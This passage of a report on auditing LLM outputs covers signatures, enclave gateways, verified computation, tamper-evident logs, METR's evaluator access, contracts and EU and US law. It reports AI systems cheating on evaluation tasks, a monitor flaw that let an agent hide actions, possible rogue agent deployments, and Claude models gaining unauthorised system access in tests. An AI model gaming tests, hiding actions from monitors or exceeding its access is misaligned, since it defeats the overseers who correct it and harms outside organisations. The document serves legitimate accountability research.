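The provider also chooses what counts as the original. If it signs after its own output filter has run, *A* is the hash of the filtered answer. The signatures then show what relays and gateways did, but the raw output *y* and the raw rate *r* remain hidden. AEX would allow the provider to sign before filtering and then issue a receipt for the filter, but few companies are likely to do so voluntarily.

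Signed responses and receipts depend on trusting the signer. A relay can create its own key and sign answers from a cheaper model, and those signatures will be technically valid. Guan therefore warns that finding a working public key isn't enough, and that users have to decide which signers they accept. Customers of a reseller should get the provider's key directly from the provider. Anyone who steals the provider's private key can sign anything in its name until the provider withdraws the key and users' software stops accepting it.

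Guan suggests combining signatures with statistical tests, because a signature shows who vouched for an answer and a test shows whether the answers look like the advertised model's. If a provider's signatures are valid but its answers fail the test, the relay is probably not to blame.

### Whether large providers sign their answers

No large provider appears to sign its answers in a form that customers can check. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's cloud service and AWS in September and found that none issues a certificate for each answer. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledged that users cannot check whether a response came from the model the developer names.

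Some API responses include a field called "signature", which can mislead customers. In Anthropic's API, this field holds an encrypted copy of Claude's reasoning, which only Anthropic's servers can check. The answer itself has no signature field.

Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar encrypted record for Gemini. Gemini 3 models return an error if the record is missing from certain tool calls that the customer sends back. When a model makes several calls at once, only the first has a record. Google also publishes two dummy values that switch off the check, for developers who bring in calls from another model. Neither company designed these fields to let users verify answers.

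With many Claude models, a relay's customer who also has an Anthropic account could in principle use Anthropic's field by sending a reasoning block directly to Anthropic to see whether its servers accept it. Acceptance would be evidence that the reasoning came from Claude, but not that the relay left the answer unchanged. With four newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic limits each block to the account that produced it and linked accounts. Relays normally use their own accounts, so their customers usually can't run this check on those models.

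In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked for a way to prove to strangers that OpenAI had returned a particular text, since a screenshot or saved copy could have been altered. Another participant replied that the hard part would be protecting the signing key, because OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some of them in other companies' data centres. The developer suggested a separate signing service with tighter access. That seems reasonable, although every provider that hosts the same model would need its own key or access to the service.

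meawoppl (2026), in *sign your outputs*, a blog post, blames economics instead. On this view, adding signatures would take the companies about an afternoon, but a signed answer has value to third parties. A customer could pay once for a signed contract analysis and pass it to a hundred others, who would no longer need to ask the model. The argument might hold for answers that many people want, but most business requests concern one customer's own documents, and relays already store and reuse unsigned answers. The estimate of an afternoon also ignores the work of protecting and replacing keys.

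The post proposes that the company hash the request and the answer, then sign both hashes along with the model's name and the time. This would work for customers who connect directly to the provider. But the proposal has no receipts for permitted changes, so the signature check would fail whenever the farm insurer's gateway masked a name.

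## Attested gateways, verified computation and logs

Signed answers require the provider's cooperation. Without it, the operator of a gateway or relay can still offer a different kind of evidence by running its software on hardware that reports which program is loaded.

### How sealed hardware reports its code

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Xie and colleagues describe how a user's software can check one before sending it anything:

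1. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the exact program loaded into it. This hash is the program's measurement.
2. The user's software sends the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurement, the random number and the enclave's encryption key.
4. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and only then sends the request, encrypted for that enclave.

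The random number stops the operator from reusing an old attestation. Including the encryption key stops the operator from showing a genuine attestation while reading the requests on an ordinary server.

A measurement means little until someone has read the program's source code, built it and obtained the same hash. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one chip maker's enclaves, points out that attestation shows what code the machine loaded but not whether the code is correct.

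### Proving what a relay or a filter did

Xie and colleagues built a relay called AEGIS that runs only its forwarding code in an enclave. Account selection and billing run outside it and have no access to the text. The enclave forwards requests and answers unchanged, and only to addresses fixed in its program. Running the relay in an enclave rather than outside one adds about 2 milliseconds to a small request.

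The forwarding code is only 851 lines long, so a customer can realistically have it checked. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, one AI coding assistant found eight and another found all ten. The operator also records each version in a public log, so it can't quietly give one customer a different program.

AEGIS does not alter what passes through it, so evidence that its code ran is also evidence that the answer arrived as the provider sent it. If a gateway masks names or converts formats, attestation shows only that its code ran. An auditor has to read that code, and perhaps the original text, to find out what the gateway changed.

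Enclaves can also show that a filter ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a developer loads an open-source filter into an enclave, followed by an AI agent whose instructions stay secret. Each answer comes with an attestation that contains the filter program's measurement and a hash of the request and the answer. The researchers changed the filter's code, the attestation or the answer in 210 trials, and the checks caught every change. Running in the enclave made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower.

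The attestation shows only that the filter ran. One of the filters tested, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe texts, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and find harmful answers that pass it. In these experiments, Llama Guard ran outside the enclave and the program called it through OpenRouter, so the attestation covered the program's code but not the model.

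An enclave's security also depends on who controls the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes attacks disclosed in 2025 in which someone with physical access inserts a device between the computer's memory and its slot. On some Intel systems, the attacker can then steal the signing key and forge attestations. Auditors therefore have less reason to trust an enclave on a relay operator's own premises than one at a well-guarded data centre. Sakurai proposes that the organisation guarding a machine certify its chip's identity number, so that users can tell the two kinds of site apart.

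### A gateway that proves its route

A gateway's customers may also want to know which model it chose and whether it switched to another after a failure. Models and prices change too often to be written into the enclave's program, because every edit would produce a new measurement. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, Wang and Tian (2026) instead keep one program in the enclave and send it a contract with each request.

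The contract lists the permitted providers, models and web addresses, which to try first, which failures justify a switch, how many attempts to allow and which price list applies. The enclave does only what both the contract and the operator's own policy permit. For example, if the farm insurer's contract allows model B only when model A times out, the insurer's software would reject an answer from B if the gateway had gone straight to B to save money.

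When the answer ends, the enclave signs a closing record. It contains every attempt in order, the provider's reported token usage, the charge, and hashes of the request and the delivered answer. In one test, Wang and Tian deleted the failed first attempt from the record and kept the second model's answer, and the customer's software rejected the altered record.

The enclave reads the usage directly from the provider's response, so the operator can't inflate the token count, as relay R11 may have done. As with AEX, the hash of the request would expose any added instructions.

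Wang and Tian ran a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology. It completed 30 live requests to a model listed as gpt-5.5, and the customer's software accepted every record. Each contract allowed only one route, so switching between models has been tested only with simulated providers.

They measured speed separately, on a single Apple computer without an enclave:

| Measurement | Ordinary gateway | Gateway with contracts |
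|---|---|---|
| Slowest 5% of requests, one at a time | Baseline | At least 0.442 ms slower |
| Slowest 5% of requests, 32 at a time | From 2.7 ms | From 4.2 ms |
| Peak requests per second | 13,500 | 10,650 |

The live model took about 1.3 seconds to begin answering, so users would not notice the added delay. Losing a fifth of peak capacity would matter more to a busy operator, and a real enclave would add overhead that these figures don't include.

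The closing records also leak information, because the operator stores them outside the enclave. They reveal the token counts, the charge and the route, including failed attempts. The hashes let outsiders test guesses at the text, as in the example of Dr Lopez's phone number. The insurer's standard refusal letters would be especially vulnerable to this, since an outsider may know almost every word.

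The operator can withhold a record, but the customer would then know that the answer was unconfirmed. The record, like a signature, can't show which model the provider actually ran, as Wang and Tian make clear.

### Checking that the claimed model ran

Verified computation addresses that gap by letting a company convince an outsider that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing private data, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

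For open-weight models, an auditor can repeat the calculation. In *DiFR*, the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which leaves almost no freedom in the choice of each token. Within 300 tokens, this reliably detected a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per number, with no extra work for the provider.

For closed models, the provider has to produce a proof. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided one run of Llama-2-70B, a fairly large open model from 2023, into 163 chunks. The program first committed to the values passing between all the chunks, then proved that the first chunk, the last chunk and three others chosen at random were computed correctly. This took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. If one of the other 161 chunks were false, a single audit would catch it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. A 95%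 chance of catching it would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

The proof also covers a version of the model converted to simpler arithmetic. In a test on ordinary text, a converted model's most likely next token matched the original's only about 85% of the time.

### IMMACULATE, step by step

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, reduce the cost by auditing a few requests and tolerating small numerical differences. They assume that a dishonest provider wants to save money or overcharge, and therefore cheats on at least 10% of requests. It may use a cheaper model, run the right model at lower precision, or report too many tokens. They also assume that it can't distinguish the auditor from other customers. An audit then works as follows:

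1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to run.
2. For every request, its server saves the scores the model gave to possible next tokens. It returns the answer, the token count and a hash of those scores combined with a random value.
3. The auditor, posing as a customer, receives an answer and then asks for a proof.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model on the same request, forces it to choose the same tokens, and measures how far its probabilities are from the saved ones at each token.
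5. The provider proves that it did this correctly, and the auditor receives the distances but not the model.
6. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

Forcing the same tokens matters because hardware produces slightly different numbers from one run to the next, even when no one has tampered with it. One different token early in an answer could change everything after it.

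The distance is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With Llama 3 70B, it exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens when the provider was honest. That share rose to 1.7% with an 8-bit version of the model, and to 11% when a much smaller Llama model wrote the answers.

Guo and colleagues set the thresholds so that fewer than one in 100,000 honest answers would be flagged. They extrapolated that figure because none of the honest answers they tested was flagged. The table gives the share of dishonest answers flagged, which varied across three sets of questions.

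| Advertised model | 8-bit version served | Smaller model served |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5.3% to 9.7% | 42% to 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3% to 3.6% | 96% to 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.0% to 5.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3.0% to 10.3% | Not tested |

Even low detection rates are enough if the auditor tests often. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each dishonest answer has a 1% chance of being flagged. An auditor who checks 3,000 answers a day would expect three flags. If the auditor rejects any provider with four or more flags in a day, this provider has about a 35% chance of being rejected on any one day and almost no chance of going a month without rejection. The auditor would reject an honest provider on fewer than one day in ten million.

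The result depends heavily on the assumption that the provider cheats on 10% of requests. If it cheated on only 1%, the same rule would catch it about once in ten years.

Saving the scores reduced the number of requests an honest provider's servers could handle by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical only because audits are rare. The provider can delete the saved data after a set time if nobody asks for an audit.

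Guo and colleagues present the method as working without trusted hardware, but their experiments produced the proofs inside an Intel enclave. The provider being audited would normally control that machine, which would give it the physical access that the 2025 attacks require. A purely cryptographic proof would avoid this problem but require much more computation. Asking for a proof also identifies the auditor's account, so the auditor would need to use many accounts, or to collect answers and reveal them together.

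IMMACULATE's proof concerns the tokens the model chose, so it doesn't protect an answer that someone changes afterward. If the insurer's gateway masks the farmer's name, the proof no longer matches the letter, and the auditor can't tell from the proof what changed or who changed it. If a relay alters another customer's tool call, nobody asks for a proof of that answer. Guo and colleagues also exclude cheating that requires extra computing from the provider, so their threat model doesn't cover a provider that runs the advertised model and then has a second model rewrite its answer.

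### Tamper-evident logs

To investigate one particular answer afterwards, an auditor needs a record made at the time. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a technique that *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. If *R*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th record and *h* is the hash function, then

*H*<sub>*i*</sub> = *h*(*H*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *R*<sub>*i*</sub>)

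If someone edits record 500 in a log of 1,000, *H*<sub>500</sub> no longer matches, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will find the break there. But the log's operator could also recalculate every hash from 500 to 1,000 and present a consistent forgery. The operator therefore has to give the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. If the auditor received *H*<sub>1000</sub> yesterday, no rewritten log can reproduce it.

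*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) raises this problem with CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. CloudTrail checks its own logs for changes, which is little help if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

Operators of large logs often arrange the entries' hashes in a tree, hashing them in pairs until one remains at the top. A customer can then check a single entry against the top hash without seeing anyone else's entries. According to *Right to History* (2026), the proof for one entry in a log of 80 million events is only about 3 kilobytes.

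*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies hash chains to the whole life of an AI system. Each entry records its number, the time, the system and person responsible, the type of event, the model and deployment, its own hash and the previous entry's hash. The events include requests, responses, filter interventions, changes to settings, and human decisions such as approving a release. If the insurer's filter suddenly began masking claim numbers, an investigator could see which setting had changed just before and who had approved it. The order of events wouldn't prove that the change caused the fault, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge.

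A hash chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If customers keep the entry number or signed receipt for each answer, an auditor can check the log for gaps.

### The minimum record for one altered answer

The open-source prototype by Ojewale and colleagues logs one hash for each response. That is too little for an altered answer, which exists in two versions. An auditor investigating one needs at least seven items:

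| Item | What it helps the auditor establish |
|---|---|
| Request (*q*) | Whether the record concerns this customer's request |
| Executed request (*q′*) | Whether someone added or removed instructions before the model read it |
| Raw output (*y*) | What the model wrote |
| Delivered output (*z*) | What went to the user |
| Filter version | Which rules applied |
| Serving model | Whether the requested model or a fallback answered |
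| Time | Which settings and approvals were in force |

With the raw output and the filter version, the auditor can rerun the filter and see whether it produces the delivered output. This works well for a filter that masks names by fixed rules, but a language model that rewrites answers may produce different wording each time.

Usually no single company can complete the record. The insurer's gateway can record what the clerk's software sent and received, but only the provider can record the executed request and the raw output. Each party can log what came in and what went out under a shared request number. If the hash of what the provider sent differs from the hash of what the gateway received, the change happened between them. Companies that don't want to exchange full logs can exchange signed references to the relevant entries, as Ojewale and colleagues suggest.

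### Keeping evidence without keeping the data

The raw output may include what the filter removed, such as the farmer's name and phone number or instructions for making a poison. A complete log therefore creates a second copy of the material the company was trying to contain. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries where possible, with stricter controls on any fuller records. The four main ways to limit the risk each lose different evidence.

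**Sealed storage** keeps everything but encrypts it, ideally so that the company can't read it without the auditor's key. An auditor can check any individual answer, including what a filter removed and whether it should have been removed. But the personal data still exists, and anyone who steals both the files and the key can read it.

**Short retention** means keeping the full record for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, then deleting it. The auditor can check everything until then. If the farmer appeals after six weeks, the original letter will be gone. The law may also set a minimum period for keeping logs.

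**Sampling** means keeping the full text of a random share of answers, which is good for measuring error rates. If the filter blocked 10,000 answers in a year, reading a random 400 would show what share of the blocks were justified, to within about five percentage points. The earlier calculation of a model's raw rate was missing this figure. But if the company keeps only 1% of answers, there is a 99% chance that it has no copy of the farmer's answer.

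The company also must not choose the sample itself. It should first give the auditor hashes of all its records, and the auditor should then pick the random numbers. Lim and Yong show that this order matters in their proof system, because a dishonest operator who can work out the sample in advance can keep altering the data until the sample misses the fault. Each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds in their test.

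**Storing hashes only** keeps no readable text. If the farmer kept his letter, an auditor can confirm that it is the one the gateway sent. Comparing the hashes of *y* and *z* also shows whether the answer changed, but nobody can find out how unless someone kept the original. If each hash includes a separately stored random value to prevent guessing, deleting that value later makes the hash useless for recovering the text.

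These methods work better together. A company could keep hashes of every answer for years, sealed copies of the full text until the deadline for complaints has passed, and a small sealed sample for longer. An auditor could then investigate recent complaints and measure the filter's mistakes, while the company would delete most of the personal data within months.

### What each method can answer

The table compares the methods on the questions an auditor may ask about an answer.

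| Method | What did the model generate? | What did the user receive? | Who changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Estimates only, and nothing about a single past answer | Known for the auditor's own requests, estimated for other users | Unknown, unless the auditor can test parts of the path separately |
| Signatures and receipts | The text the provider signed, which it may already have filtered | Confirmed if the user's software checks the signatures | Each party that signed a receipt; an unsigned change can be placed between two signers |
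| Attested gateways | Unknown; the gateway sees only what the provider sends | Confirmed as far as the user's software, if the connection ends in the enclave | Shows what the gateway's code could have changed, but nothing about the provider |
| Verified computation | Confirmed for audited requests, within a numerical tolerance | Not covered | Not covered |
| Tamper-evident logs | Available if the provider recorded the raw output and someone kept it | Available if the last intermediary recorded what it sent | Can be traced if every party kept honest records |

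## Evaluator access, contracts and legal duties

Most of the evidence about what a model generated belongs to the company that runs it. A few outside evaluators now see some of this evidence under agreements they negotiate with the company. Ordinary customers, such as the farm insurer, have to rely on their contracts and the law.

### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

The nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to METR, OpenAI provided API access to the final version and to a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, along with the raw reasoning traces, which customers never receive. OpenAI also sent a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex, and updated its answers to an earlier METR questionnaire.

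An evaluator with both versions can measure how much the safeguards stop, but METR concentrated on the model's abilities. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended on how METR treated cheating. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

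| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but an evaluator who knew only which tasks the model had passed would have arrived at the highest one.

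The tests also had a limit that better access to the model would not remove. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught them. But a later model that seemed to misbehave less often might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that evaluators can't rule this out by testing a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

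### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort evaluators' access into three levels, each of which includes the one below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | What an auditor could learn about the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ordinary requests, a version without safety training, raw reasoning, and a switch for the filters | System prompt, list of safeguards and figures on how well they work | How often the model and the whole system produce prohibited answers |
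| AL2 | Token probabilities, retraining on the evaluator's own data, and the filters' response to each prompt | Sampling settings and a detailed account of the company's own tests | Which filter acted on which answer |
| AL3 | The model's internal calculations and the filters themselves | Filter thresholds, safety training data and full internal test reports | How each filter behaves on its own |

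Evaluators get at least 20 business days under AL1 and AL2, and more under AL3. Companies have often given them less time. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo, another evaluation group, had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol itself was at about AL1. METR had the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, but its list of the access it received doesn't include token probabilities or the chance to retrain the model. In a pilot assessment of four companies earlier in the year, METR also saw raw reasoning from their most capable internal models and private information about how each company monitored its AI agents.

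CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a visit to OpenAI by two researchers, one each from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's devices, with an escort, for 16 working days from July 21 to August 11. They could read internal code and documents about the monitoring system, and they found a flaw that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

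In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material stayed off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated news report. By the standards of Charnock and colleagues, this access is close to the highest level for information about safety and well below it for information about the model's design. They expect the level to vary between areas and do not require a company to offer the same level in all of them.

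AL1 is enough to measure the raw rate directly. But all three levels concern the provider's own systems, so even an evaluator with AL3 access would learn nothing about the insurer's gateway or a relay that changed the claim number after the answer left the provider.

### When the company edits the auditor's report

An evaluator's published report can also differ from the original draft. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that, for this reason, nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

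METR's good faith is not in doubt here, but an outsider can't tell a report that the company approved unchanged from one that it approved after cuts, unless the evaluator may say which it is. METR's agreements during 2026 differed on this point:

| Assessment | The company's power over the text | What readers learned about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies' internal agents, February to March | Redact its own non-public information, or leave without notice | Only cuts METR thought highly relevant |
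| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Approve the whole post | METR's assurance that no conclusion changed |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Redact the public summary | The evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | Veto or redact the review | There were no redactions |
| AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Which important evidence was missing |

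METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, which METR considered an improvement. However, each could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so the report would not show whether a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after an embarrassing finding.

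METR was also unusually open about holding back. It said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, because its work depends on good relations with them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it does accept free access and tokens, so a company can make its work harder by limiting either, even without editing its reports.

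OpenAI received a 61-page report on the visit, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad, much shorter summary. Its readers would know that the monitoring had serious flaws but could not judge how serious the other flaws were.

### The review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR a fuller one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards.

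Examples in the fuller version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have overrated the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. A reasoning summary has the same effect when it leaves out the step an auditor most needs to see.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and asked only for minor changes. METR has also published harsher judgments of the company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but thought models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

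Redaction powers have not stopped METR from disagreeing in public, but they have limited how far readers can check its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

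The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included an analysis of possible bottlenecks (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Whether that pace continues depends largely on the bottlenecks, so outsiders could read the estimate but not the analysis they would need to project it forward.

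Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field is not ready to rely on private verdicts. An accountant can check a company's books in private because accountants agree on what the books should contain. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra thinks safety standards can't develop if the public has to depend on judgments it can't inspect. This objection applies most strongly to broad questions of risk and less to whether a filter changed an answer, since two auditors with the same records should agree on that.

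Under its October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what Anthropic removed. The company plans three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest, which currently includes the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish. A published report should state its author's tier, because an evaluator who needs permission may have had to leave out unfavorable findings.

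### Terms a customer could ask for

A customer has far less bargaining power than METR but more reason to care about the whole path an output takes. If the farm insurer were renewing its contracts with its gateway supplier and the company that runs the model, seven terms would make it possible to check the letters later. Only some of these terms have counterparts in published terms, product documentation or law.

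| Term | Closest real example | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose every kind of change to requests and answers | The EU's code of practice, which covers information for evaluators | Customers, gateways and relays |
| Mark each intervention in the response | Refusal codes from Anthropic and filter marks from Microsoft | They appear in product documentation, which the company can revise |
| Give notice before changing a filter | None found | Anthropic promises notice when it retires a model, but a filter can change under the same model name |
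| Treat test accounts like customers' accounts | None found | |
| Keep the raw and delivered outputs | The AI Act's rules on logs for high-risk systems | The rules name neither text |
| Give audit rights that also bind subcontractors | EU rules for financial companies | Other industries |
| Permit testing and publication | AWS's terms on benchmarks | The tester must disclose how to repeat the test |

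The first term should cover kinds of change, not every instance. The insurer needs to know that its gateway masks names, and that its provider may replace a blocked answer with one from another model. The provider would not have to reveal its filter's threshold. Anthropic's silent limit on Claude Fable 5 would have been hard to reconcile with this term, because the company disclosed it only in the system card.

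A promise of notice works only if the company knows that its filter has changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a large gap in Anthropic's filter coverage. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same Anthropic report, says that a gap in the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers went unnoticed for eleven months. A contract could also require the provider to test regularly that each filter is running and to tell customers when a test fails.

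The same episode shows why accounts need equal treatment. Contractors' chats evidently went through different safeguards from other traffic. An auditor using a contractor's account would have drawn the wrong conclusion about customers, and one using a customer's account would have missed the gap. Evaluators sometimes need special treatment, as METR did when it tested the version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. The contract should require the provider to say which accounts are special and to give the auditor some that are not. Since a provider could break this promise without anyone noticing, the auditor should also buy a few accounts under other names.

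Anthropic's experience is a good argument for keeping records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the search missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a second stage reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others as serious. If it had deleted transcripts after six months, it might never have found the fourth incident.

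All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. The partner's set-up was connected to the internet by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation. Audit rights that cover only the company that signed the contract would not apply to a supplier like this one, or to the second relay in a chain of resellers.

Some customers already have wider rights. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025, contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must give the company, any auditor it appoints and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A supplementary regulation of 2025 extends these rights to certain subcontractors. If the farm insurer is in the EU and treats claims handling as a critical function, it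 should be able to demand an audit of its gateway supplier. However, DORA doesn't prescribe what the supplier must record, so the auditor could find only hashes, or no records.

The EU's general data protection law has a similar rule for any company that processes personal data on another's behalf. The company's contract must allow audits, and the company must pass the same data protection duties on to its subcontractors. Such an audit covers how the farmer's data is handled and would cover the letter's accuracy only incidentally.

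Permission to test is the easiest contract term to find. AWS's service terms allow customers to benchmark its services and publish the results if they disclose everything needed to repeat the test. This condition is sensible for speed tests but awkward for an auditor whose test questions work only while they stay secret. The auditor could publish each set of questions after using it and write new ones for the next test. Auditors don't need permission to test open-weight models, and METR has evaluated several from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

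### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains rules on logs, supplier agreements and official evaluations, but they apply to different systems and began at different times.

The rules on logs cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. Such a system must automatically record events over its lifetime, and the companies that provide and use it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also have written agreements with the suppliers of their AI components and services, specifying the information, technical access and help the providers need to comply with the Act.

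These rules would help an auditor, but they don't require the log to contain both the raw and the delivered output. They also require an agreement only between the provider of the high-risk system and its own suppliers, so a relay further along the chain may have no agreement with anyone the auditor can reach. The farm insurer's letters about dead cattle probably fall outside the high-risk category. The rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring.

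A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude. Since August 2, 2025, their providers have had to give companies that build on the models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limits, among other duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious risks on a large scale. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

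API access could mean access to the ordinary filtered service, which would show the Commission only the delivered rate. To learn more, the Commission would need to ask specifically for an unfiltered version, the raw reasoning and the filter's records. The Act allows such requests, so the value of an evaluation will depend on how well officials write them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about outside evaluators. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, while Meta declined. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched and found nobody qualified.

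According to Charnock and colleagues, the code calls for evaluators to receive "appropriate" access, information and time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After release, evaluators must have access to the model's reasoning and to versions of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. Depending on the risk and the test, the company must also provide the system prompt, training data and past results. Charnock and colleagues interpret AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as matching the state of the art, but acknowledge that others may read "appropriate" differently.

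The code also goes some way towards permitting independent testing. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing models after release or publishing their findings, provided the evaluators respect conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was about a test before release, under a non-disclosure agreement, in which OpenAI kept a right of approval.

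EU rules do not fit chatbot filters very well. Stanusch and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act, which regulates content moderation, was written for platforms that host users' posts. The AI Act covers chatbots but does not address moderation. A chatbot built into a very large search engine, such as Copilot in Bing, falls under the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risks, including risks to elections. A developer API with the same filter has no comparable connection to those rules.

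### What US state law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The summary must explain how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to hire evaluators, log raw outputs or mark filtered ones.

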